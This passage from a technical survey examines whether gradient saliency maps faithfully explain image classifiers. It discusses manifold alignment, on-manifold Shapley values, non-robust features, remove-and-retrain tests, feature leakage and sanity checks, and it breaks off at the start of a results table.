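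Bordt and colleagues repeated the measurement on five more datasets, including small photographs, chest X-rays and eye scans. The gradient's fraction was above chance on all of them, but always lower than that of SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The margin over chance can be small. On the CIFAR-10 photographs in their user study, the gradient's average fraction was 0.27, compared with about 0.2 for chance. Srinivas and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks trained with little or no regularisation were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. Differences in the networks or the size of the noise may explain these opposite results.

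A higher fraction doesn't necessarily mean a map describes the network better. Gradient times input scores every black pixel as zero, and most of the black background stays black when a digit changes slightly. Multiplying a random map by the digit would probably raise that map's fraction too, even though the result would contain no information about the network.

### Alignment rises and then decays

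Bordt and colleagues found that on MNIST32 the fraction started at the chance level, rose quickly in the first steps of training, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Robust training avoided the decline. They also trained a network on random labels and concluded that networks learn some properties of the manifold from the images alone.

The decline doesn't contradict the result for linear models, in which training never changes the perpendicular part of the weights, because that result requires flat data. When a fully connected network trains on an image of a seven, it adds multiples of that image to its first-layer weights. A faint seven on top of a three is not a realistic change to the three, so training on one image can add to the perpendicular part of the gradient at another. This makes the decline possible but doesn't explain why the fraction rises first.

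### A perfect classifier with perpendicular gradients

Better accuracy doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bordt and colleagues prove that, in any number of dimensions above one, a classifier can have zero test error on some dataset while its gradient lies in the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and is perpendicular to it for more than 49%.

In two dimensions, the data lie on the outline of a square, and the class depends on whether a point is in the left or the right half, with a narrow gap between the classes. The classifier with the widest margin uses only the horizontal position, x₁, so its gradient is the same horizontal arrow at every data point. This arrow runs along the outline on the top and bottom sides and is perpendicular to it on the left and right sides. The proof smooths the corners, so each case covers slightly less than half of the outline. In more dimensions,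 the outline becomes a longer closed curve that runs along x₁ for half its length.

Bordt and colleagues use the theorem to argue that aligned gradients require a change to the architecture or the training. But the square also shows that a perpendicular gradient can be informative. On the right side, moving up or down never changes x₁, so the projected gradient is zero and its map is blank. Yet x₁ is the only feature the classifier uses, and it would decide the effect of a larger realistic change, such as moving around the corner and across to the left side. The full gradient correctly identifies x₁.

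### What people see in the maps

Bordt and colleagues hypothesise that maps are "more structured and explanatory" the more they align with the tangent space. In their example of a handwritten three, the tangent part of the map had negative scores where extra strokes would turn the three into an eight. The perpendicular parts of their maps looked like unrelated spots.

They also showed pairs of maps to 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. The students chose the map that better highlighted the object for photographs, and the more structured map for digits. They could also answer that the two were similar.

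| Maps compared (average fraction in tangent space) | Chose the map with the higher fraction | Chose the other map | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10: gradient times input (0.43) and gradient (0.27) | 217 | 36 | 47 |
| MNIST32: tangent part (1) and perpendicular part (0) of a map | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| MNIST32: two maps of the same digit (0.38 and 0.32) | 315 | 143 | 142 |

The results are clear, but they measure how much structure people see. The researchers told the students nothing about classifiers or explanations, so the students couldn't judge whether a map matched what a network responded to. The instructions for the digit tasks used random dots as the example of an unstructured image and the letter A as the example of a structured one. Gradient times input has a further advantage with photographs, because multiplying by the image puts some of the object's outline into the map whether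 or not the network uses that outline.

Bordt and colleagues concede that a map can look structured without explaining the classifier. A random combination of tangent directions, for example, looks structured but has no connection to the classifier. They therefore propose alignment with the tangent space only as a necessary condition, alongside tests of whether the map depends on the model. They would still reject a map perpendicular to the tangent space, even if the model were highly sensitive to changes in that direction.

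In another experiment, they ranked the pixels of MNIST32 by how much of each pixel's direction lies in the tangent space, which ignores the classifier. On a benchmark that removes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network, this ranking did better than every explanation method they tested. A ranking based only on the manifold can therefore score well as an explanation, though they point out that this one would fail for images that contain a second, irrelevant object. Srinivas and colleagues similarly distinguish the data manifold from what they call the signal manifold. Changing the background behind a cat is realistic, so it is a tangent direction, but it may be irrelevant to the label.

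### Behaviour that no real input elicits

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue against explaining a model by its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. They discuss Shapley values, not gradients, but the problem is similar. The usual calculation measures what a group of features contributes by keeping those features and filling in the rest from other examples. With images of digits, this can combine the top of a three with scattered pixels from a seven. The model never learned to handle such hybrids, so its output for them may be arbitrary, which they call a garbage-in-garbage-out problem. Their on-manifold version fills in only values that are plausible given the features it keeps.

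Frye and colleagues tested the usual Shapley values and the on-manifold version on 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features. In a normal point, all the features are noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five are readings of the opposite value. A tree-based model separated the outliers perfectly, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the highest scores. The usual Shapley values were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and for two thirds at the highest, because filling in features from other points turned normal points into outliers. The on-manifold values were wrong far less often.

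This is good evidence that unrealistic inputs can spoil an explanation of why a point is unusual. But the correct answer in this test comes from how the data were made, so it doesn't establish which features the trees relied on. The usual Shapley values may have accurately described how the trees responded to hybrids.

In their second experiment, on discrimination, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on using the person's sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The usual Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, but the on-manifold values stayed similar. Other features can reveal a person's sex, so a network can keep the same bias without using the entry for sex. The on-manifold values are more useful for uncovering this bias, but zero correctly describes the effect of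 changing only that entry.

Frye and colleagues also show what on-manifold values describe when a model is as good as possible, so that its outputs equal the true probabilities of each label y. Averaging these outputs over plausible values of the missing features gives

average of P(y | kept features, filled-in features) = P(y | kept features)

The right-hand side contains only the data. To check this, Frye and colleagues explained one random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained 1,024 separate forests, one for each subset of the ten features, and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The on-manifold values for the single forest agreed with these improvements. Frye and colleagues present this as a strength, but critics object to it because the explanation of an ideal model is only a description of the data.

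### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are the main evidence that the strange-looking parts of a gradient reflect how the model behaves. These are images with a barely visible change that makes the classifier give the wrong label. An attacker usually finds the change by following the gradient. Because the network responds to such changes, a saliency map that left them out would hide part of how the network behaves.

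Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, go further and argue that such changes often use patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs. For each CIFAR-10 training photograph, they picked a random new class, added a tiny change that made a standard network assign that class, and gave the photograph the new label. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog with the label "cat". But a new network trained only on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

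In a stricter version, all photographs of one class received the same wrong label, so anything visible in them pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still classified 43.7% of unaltered photographs correctly, so it must have learned from patterns in the tiny changes that such photographs also contain. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class but a tiny change can reverse them.

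They conclude from this that methods designed to make maps look cleaner may hide features the network uses. As long as networks rely on patterns that people can't see, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

The experiment also makes the term "off-manifold" harder to apply. If real photographs contain these patterns, the patterns belong on the manifold even though they look like noise. An autoencoder that compresses a photograph from 3,072 values to 144 probably discards many of them, so using it to judge realism would misclassify them as unrealistic. Bordt and colleagues avoided this error by training their CIFAR10 classifier on the rebuilt photographs. But a network trained on the original photographs could use patterns missing from the rebuilt ones.

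Others doubt that these patterns explain all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are and whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights rather than a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. The distinction matters for understanding the data, but blind spots and useful patterns are both facts about the network, and someone who wants to know how it can fail needs to know about both.

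### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither kind of explanation is right in general. They compare Shapley values that change features independently with Shapley values that respect correlations. For a linear model, the independent version gives feature i the score

wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

so a feature with zero weight always scores zero. The version that respects correlations divides the credit among correlated features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received a share of the credit, although the model never used it. Projecting a gradient can have the same effect. The function 2a ignores an object's length in centimetres, yet its projected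 gradient gives the centimetre column most of the score.

They tested the two versions on tasks where people want different things. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant tried to lower the predicted risk by setting the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time. Following the independent version's ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, which is unsurprising because that version measures the effect of changing one feature and leaving the others alone.

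The other task was to find the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. Their sparse linear model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group. The version that accounts for correlations recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model hadn't used. Training a different linear model that spread its weights over correlated genes worked about as well and took seconds instead of six hours.

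Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations should usually be true to the model, but that those used for scientific discovery should be true to the data. Their drug example suggests that even scientists may do better to choose a suitable model and explain it accurately.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) finds problems with both on- and off-manifold Shapley values. If no two applicants share an income, age or debt, estimating plausible values from exact matches gives every feature the same score, even if the model treats the features very differently. The paper also shows that someone can manipulate both kinds of Shapley value by changing the model only where data are rare. Its alternative accounts for both the model and the density of the data, but gives up some of the usual axioms.

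Mathematics settles part of the dispute for gradients. The full and projected gradients predict the same effect for any small realistic change, because the perpendicular part that projection removes contributes nothing. For a small unrealistic change, such as the clerk's typing error in the metre column, only the full gradient predicts the effect correctly.

Projection therefore cannot make a gradient more faithful to small realistic changes, and it makes the gradient less faithful to unrealistic ones. It can, however, make the map harder to misread. For the logit 3x₁ − x₂, the unprojected gradient gives separate scores of 3 and −1. A viewer may conclude that the second feature counts against the class, although in realistic inputs it rises and falls only with the first. Anders and colleagues also showed that projected maps are harder to manipulate. These are good reasons to show a projected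 map to someone who cares only about realistic inputs, but they don't justify calling the rest of the gradient an error.

### Estimating the manifold

Separating the two parts requires a model of the data, and Sarpong and Commey point out that someone must also check that this model is valid. Bordt and colleagues explain that when the model is an autoencoder, the measurement is informative only if the code is much shorter than the image. If the code had as many numbers as the image has pixels, the fraction would be 1 for every map. But the autoencoders that produce the most realistic images need codes almost that long, and shorter codes give blurrier images.

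The length of the code also determines the chance level. For the chest X-rays, Bordt and colleagues used a code of 7,168 numbers for 57,344 pixels and list a chance level of 0.20, but their formula gives 0.35. Their claim that gradients beat chance is therefore less certain for that dataset.

Newer work uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* that when an image has only a little noise, the model's correction points straight back to the manifold. Corrections for many slightly noisy copies of an image therefore reveal the directions perpendicular to the manifold, and the remaining directions form the tangent space. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses the same approach but warns that both diffusion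 model training and the estimates can be unstable. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) uses a diffusion model to test attributions. It removes the highlighted features from an image, adds slight noise, and denoises the result with the model so that the test image looks more realistic.

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model to estimate an on-manifold gradient from the classifier's outputs alone. They add noise to copies of an image, let the diffusion model clean them, and record how each pixel varies together with the output across these realistic neighbours:

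covariance of pixels and output ≈ (covariance of the pixels) · gradient

Suppose the data lie on the line x₂ = x₁ and the neighbours of (1, 1) are (0.9, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1). The logit 3x₁ − x₂ is 1.8 at the first and 2.2 at the second. Each feature deviates from its mean by 0.1 and the logit by 0.2 in the same direction, so each feature's covariance with the logit is 0.02. The vector of covariances, (0.02, 0.02), points along the line, and the calculation never used the gradient (3, −1). The method relies on the manifold being almost flat near the image and on the diffusion model producing neighbours that lie on it. It also gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more, so it isn't a plain projection.

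In their 2024 abstract, Kim and colleagues wrote that off-manifold attributions lead to explanations "not actually faithful to the model". Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025) dropped this claim from the published version and wrote only that such explanations are "not amenable to human perception". The evidence supports the second claim much better. Classifiers with the logits 2x₁ and 3x₁ − x₂ have the same outputs at both neighbours, so the method would give them the same scores, although they respond differently when only one feature changes.

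## Do large gradients mark the features that decide the class?

Pixels with large positive gradients usually carry more information about the class than randomly chosen pixels, but so do pixels with strongly negative gradients. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, kept a tenth of the pixels in every image, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks reached these accuracies:

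| Images | Random tenth | Tenth with the highest gradients | Tenth with the lowest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 78.6% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 63.3% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| STL-10 photographs | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

In both collections of photographs, the tenth of pixels with the most negative gradients was slightly more informative than the tenth with the most positive. Someone who explains a label using only the pixels with the most positive gradients would therefore overlook others that are about as informative.

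Training new networks for every test takes a lot of compute and makes the results harder to interpret, but researchers do it because the simpler test can be badly misleading.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the pixels with the highest saliency scores from an image, usually by painting them grey or black, and runs the classifier again. If the class score falls quickly as more pixels are removed, those pixels apparently matter to the classification. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Both tests measure only how faithfully the map reflects the classifier's response to masking.

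These tests are still standard. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to compare attribution methods, with the plain gradient as one of the baselines. The paper's own method divides a photograph into 64 regions and searches for the combination that best preserves the class score when everything else is masked. This search has an advantage in the tests because it optimises nearly the same quantity that they measure. It is a sensible choice for someone who wants to know the effect of masking, but its high score is little evidence about the effects of other kinds of change.

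Other recent benchmarks use several tests. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) runs 13 attribution methods on 8 networks with the same 1,000 photographs, and scores faithfulness, localisation, robustness and complexity separately. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) compares 15 methods on nine measures.

Deletion tests are flawed mainly because masked images look nothing like the training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs masked in this way reached 63.53%. The masked photographs still held most of the information about the class, and the first network failed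 because it had never seen such images. Since random deletion can ruin a classifier's accuracy, a fall in accuracy is poor evidence that a saliency map found the right pixels.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the top-ranked pixels with grey in all training and test images and then training a new network. They call this ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The new network can learn to handle the grey areas, so a fall in its accuracy should mean that information is missing.

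They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, a collection of food photographs and a collection of bird photographs. For each ranking, they removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and trained five networks at each level. They used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges, as controls. Neither depends on the classifier, so any useful explanation should beat both.

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation generally did no better than the random ranking, and they fell further behind as more pixels were removed. With 90% of the pixels removed from the ImageNet photographs, new networks reached 66.75% accuracy for the gradient ranking and 63.53% for the random one, where lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

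Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, in which they kept the top-ranked pixels. Putting the two together shows how much class information lies at either end of each ranking:

| Ranking of ImageNet pixels | Accuracy with the top 10% | Accuracy with the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.79% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
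| Guided backpropagation | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared on the gradient | 63.25% | 11.09% |

In newer experiments by Cai and colleagues, the tenth of features ranked highest by gradient and the tenth ranked lowest are both more informative than a random tenth. The ranking used signed values, so the bottom tenth contains the most negative gradients, not the smallest in magnitude. When Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking to remove the sign, the ranking became slightly better than random. The often-quoted result that gradients are worse than random therefore applies to signed rankings, whereas many saliency maps show absolute values.

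SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients of several noisy copies of the image, here 15. Removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest left almost nothing for a new network to learn from. Hooker and colleagues observed that this tended to remove whole objects, but they left open why squaring and averaging work so well together. Since the method uses only gradients, the gradients around an image must contain much information about where the object is. Yet the top tenth of pixels was no more useful than a random tenth, perhaps because neighbouring pixels in a small patch carry mostly the same information.

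### Why negative pixels help a new network

Cai and colleagues blame the poor results in the removal test on pixels with negative scores, which stay in the image longest. In one example, they scored the pixels of a handwritten seven with Integrated Gradients and removed the highest-scoring ones. The remaining negative pixels look like a one, presumably because that part of a seven is evidence for "one".

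In images of the digit one, the same shape is the main evidence for the correct class, so the test removes it. The shape then appears mostly in sevens, and a new network can learn to label it "seven". The test has made these pixels more informative than they were in the original images. Cai and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever two classes share a feature that is stronger evidence for one of them.

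They recommend keeping the top-ranked pixels instead. Integrated Gradients then did best on all three collections, with 99.0%, 83.9% and 72.0%. They take this as support for the new test because theory led them to expect that order. This argument is weak, since the test is meant to check whether the theory is right. They also filled in missing pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour that method.

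### The shape of the hole

Removing part of an image can leave clues about what was there. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces it with grey. A new network can then classify the image from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

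To see how much this matters, they trained networks on masks of CIFAR-10 photographs, which showed only the positions of the selected pixels, not their colours. The best network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and a little noise, so that the edges of the hole are hard to find. They ranked eight methods twice, first by removing the top-ranked pixels first and then by removing the bottom-ranked pixels first. The rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the new fill, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical orders. With the new fill, retraining also made little difference to the order, so they suggest skipping it, which saves about 99% of the computing time. They did not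 test plain gradients.

The leak cannot be equally large in every experiment, because the new networks in the SmoothGrad-Squared experiment could also use the holes and still reached only 11% accuracy.

### What retraining measures

Even with a perfect fill, retraining measures the information in the data, which may differ from what the original classifier used. Suppose a table lists every object's length in both metres and centimetres, and a classifier uses only the metre column. A perfect explanation ranks metres first. But if the test deletes that column, a new classifier learns from the centimetres and is just as accurate, so the explanation appears worthless.

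Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They test several levels of removal because accuracy should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. They also point out that a fall in accuracy is easier to interpret than no fall. If a new network does worse, the missing pixels held information that was nowhere else in the image, and the original network very likely used it. If the new network does equally well, the map may have been wrong, or the image may have contained the same information twice.

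### Comparing the top with the bottom

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, tests more directly whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. It ranks pixels by the absolute value of the logit's gradient. One new network then trains on images that show only the top k percent of pixels, and another on images that show only the bottom k percent:

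DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are the more informative ones.

| Images and network | After standard training | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers, fully connected | Positive | Positive and much higher |
| Fashion MNIST clothing, fully connected | Near zero | Positive |
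| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet-50 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 photographs, ResNet-18 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

Robust training, which here means training on adversarial examples, raised the score on SVHN by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points with 10% of the pixels visible. Training against larger changes raised scores further on all four datasets. Robust training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

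The negative scores don't hold for every architecture. Shah and colleagues also tried three other networks on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the pixels visible, the scores were about −5 for DenseNet, 2 for Inception and 1 for VGG, compared with roughly 15 after robust training. Overall, the size of the gradient appears to be a poor guide to which pixels are informative in standard photograph classifiers, and sometimes a misleading one.

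This result can be reconciled with Hooker and colleagues' finding that squared gradients slightly beat a random ranking, even though squared and absolute gradients rank pixels in the same order. Hooker and colleagues compared the bottom-ranked pixels with random ones, while DiffROAR compares the bottom-ranked pixels with the top-ranked ones. Both results are possible if the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels are each less informative than a random selection.

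DiffROAR shares the weaknesses of other retraining tests. Shah and colleagues assume that a new network learns the same features as the original, and they admit that this assumption keeps the test from being conclusive when the correct features aren't known. Filling the hidden pixels with noise instead of zeros didn't change their results on CIFAR-10, but noise probably doesn't hide the shape of the mask either.

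### A digit and an empty block

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, called BlockMNIST, in which the features that decide the class are known. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines through it, which is the same in every image and so carries no information about the class.

The trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Blanking out the uninformative block almost never changed a prediction, so the digit evidently decided the class. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the digit and the uninformative block, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

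Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients highlighted the uninformative block because other images have a digit in that place, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top. The gradients of these standard networks highlighted the digit but not the lower block. The lower block had the same pattern as before, so the pattern itself can't have caused the earlier highlighting. The results were similar for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

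Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top were right only about 55% of the time when it was at the bottom. They had learned to use the digit's position as well as its appearance, even though they apply the same filters everywhere.

### Feature leakage in ten numbers

A smaller example shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 for one class or −1 for the other, and the remaining nine are zero. The last five never carry a signal. Adding up the first five numbers classifies every input correctly:

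S(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

Suppose x₃ is 1. The logit is then 1, entirely because of x₃. The gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five, so the map correctly shows which numbers can carry a signal, but it gives x₃ the same score as the four others in the first five, which are zero in this input.

Any linear model has this problem, because its gradient is the same for every input. A nonlinear network could avoid it. For example, it could compute

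T(x) = sum over the first five of 2·ReLU(xᵢ − ½) − 2·ReLU(−xᵢ − ½)

T has the same value as S for every input in the data. But each term in T is zero while its number is between −½ and ½, so when x₃ is 1, the gradient is 2 for x₃ and 0 for every other number.

Shah and colleagues trained two networks on these data, each with one hidden layer of 10,000 units, and both were 100% accurate. In the network with standard training, the gradient weighted all five numbers equally, as in S. In the network trained to resist changes of up to 0.35 in every number, the gradient singled out the one that carried the signal, as in T.

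Shah and colleagues also prove a theorem about a more general version, in which each number becomes a block of numbers with a little noise. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of infinite width. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it converges to a maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the least certain example as far as possible from the wrong label. Their theorem shows that there is a maximum-margin classifier whose gradient, for every example, has the same positive length on all the blocks that can carry the signal and is zero on the others. They use the gradient of the loss, which with two classes is a multiple of the logit gradient.

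The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists. Others may have the same margin, and the proof doesn't establish which one training would find. The experiment with 10,000 units suggests that training finds the leaky kind, at least for the list of ten numbers.

### Is leakage an error?

A gradient on the empty block may be correct. If x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, S rises by 0.5 and T doesn't change, as their gradients predict. Similarly, the highlighted empty block in BlockMNIST may mean that drawing a digit there would change the output, which is true and could be useful to know.

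Shah and colleagues accept that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but they consider it misleading in an explanation. If a map highlights the empty block, most people will conclude that a pattern there influenced this prediction. The gradient accurately reflects the effect of small changes in both blocks, but it is a mistake to treat those effects as a record of what the classifier relied on.

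Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem for the ten numbers, because the four unused ones are zero. It would be less reliable for BlockMNIST, because the uninformative block contains bright lines. Shah and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and two other methods also highlighted both blocks.

One of these methods was occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Because occlusion doesn't use gradients, its maps suggest that the pattern in the uninformative block did affect the logit somewhat, even though removing it almost never changed the label.

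### Planted shortcuts

Another way to know which feature a network uses is to plant a shortcut in its training data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a network that learned to recognise cars by a white square in the corner of the image. Its accuracy was 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on those without it. When the square was present, it contained the brightest point of the saliency map 96% of the time and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map every time.

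In images without the square, the brightest point was still in the empty corner 56% of the time for the saliency map and 92% for Grad-CAM. This resembles feature leakage, but the empty corner is informative here because a missing square is evidence against "car", so the textbook counts the highlighting in Grad-CAM's favour. Whether highlighting an empty area is a fault therefore depends on whether the emptiness is evidence about the class.

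The textbook's test is also easy because whoever planted the square knows where to look. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found that attribution methods could reveal a background that a network had wrongly learned to associate with a class, but did not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. People asked to pick out defective models relied mainly on the models' predictions and failed to find the defects from the attributions.

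In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations often confirm a shortcut someone already suspects but seem to be poor at revealing unexpected ones. This seriously limits their practical use, because someone who already suspects a marker can test it directly by adding it to images and removing it.

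A planted cause can also make deletion tests more realistic. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) trains networks to switch to a certain label whenever an image contains a small trigger. It then restores the pixels highlighted by a saliency map to their values before the trigger was added, instead of painting over them. If the map has found the whole trigger, this recovers the original photograph, with no grey hole to confuse the network or reveal the class. But the test can't show whether a map would also find the more diffuse features that networks use in ordinary photographs.

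### Watermarks that predict nothing

A map that highlights a planted feature might have highlighted it even if the feature did not help to predict the class. To check this, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026, *Feature salience*) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so it helped to predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal. In the third, no photographs had the watermark.

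The first group of networks clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph, was 0.92 on similar data but fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to test photographs with and without the watermark, and compared the average score in the watermarked area with the average for the whole image.

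This ratio was around 2 under all three conditions when the watermark was present, and around 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3%. A user who saw the watermark highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the network had used it as a shortcut.

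Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mainly respond to conspicuous structures in the image. Part of the effect comes from multiplying by pixel values. When they stored the photographs with high values for dark pixels, some methods, including Integrated Gradients in two of the three conditions, gave the bright watermark less weight than the same area without it. The result may not apply to plain gradients, which don't involve this multiplication and which Clark and colleagues did not test.

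Some of the highlighting may also be faithful. For networks that had never seen a watermark, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs in each class had one. The watermark evidently disturbed their output, and a faithful map should reflect this. The evidence against the maps is stronger for the second group, whose performance barely changed when watermarks were present.

### Features that matter without predicting the class

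A classifier can also have good reason to use a feature that carries no information about the class. Suppose the class is s, which is +1 or −1, and n is random noise. The classifier sees two features, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n. On its own, x₂ is useless for predicting the class. But the best classifier computes

x₁ − x₂ = s

and so uses x₂ to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. If s is 1 and n is −3, the features are −2 and −3, and the logit is correctly 1. Setting x₂ to zero would change it to −2, which gives the wrong class.

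The gradient is (1, −1), so both features look equally important. Clark and colleagues report that Wilming and colleagues consider this a failure, because they hold that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. Wilming and colleagues found that popular attribution methods break this rule by marking suppressors as important. In an image, a watermark that covers part of a dog could be a suppressor if the network uses it to work out what the dog looks like underneath.

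The rule suits explanations meant to be true to the data, but a map that is true to this model has to include x₂.

The same distinction affects the evidence for retraining. Hooker and colleagues illustrated the need for it with artificial data in which only four of 16 features were related to the class. When they deleted the other 12 first, a linear model quickly lost accuracy unless they retrained it. They took this as proof that the simple deletion test, which skips retraining, is wrong. But all 16 features shared a strong source of noise, and a linear model could use the 12 as suppressors to cancel it. So the simple test may well have correctly measured the model's reliance on those 12 features, even though it was wrong about which features were related to the class.

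### Outlines drawn by experts

Localisation tests compare a saliency map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The pointing game, one of the measures in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline. Another measure takes as many top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and calculates the share that fall inside it. If the outline contains 500 pixels and 300 of the top 500 are inside, the score is 0.6.

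In medicine, the outline might be a radiologist's drawing of the diseased area on a chest X-ray. The score then measures how well the map agrees with the radiologist, even if the network used something else. Clark and colleagues cite research on medical classifiers that relied on chest tubes or on markers from portable X-ray machines instead of signs of disease. A faithful map of such a classifier would fail the test because it would highlight the tube or marker, while a map that highlighted the lungs in every X-ray, whatever the network did, could pass.

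A low score is also ambiguous, because the map may be wrong or the network may not use the outlined area. Distinguishing these requires a separate check that the network uses that area, such as altering it and seeing whether the output changes. BlockMNIST is a localisation test with a similar check, in which blanking out the block outside the outlined area almost never changed the prediction. The gradients of standard networks still failed the test.

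## Why do saliency maps look informative anyway?

Some saliency maps look informative because the method copies the image into them. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back to the pixels, produces nearly the same picture of a bird whether or not the network has learned to recognise birds. The plain gradient doesn't copy the image, yet its maps of trained networks often show recognisable structure. Researchers have suggested that the architecture favours image-like patterns, or that the gradient reflects what images of each class typically look like. People may also too readily accept any map that highlights the object.

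### Randomising what the network learned

If a saliency map explains a trained network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, step by step from the output layer down to the first layer, and compared the map after each step with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a standard photograph classifier.

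Second, they trained new networks on small images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images. If someone shuffled the diagnoses in a set of CT scans, retrained the network and got the same maps, those maps could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
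|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
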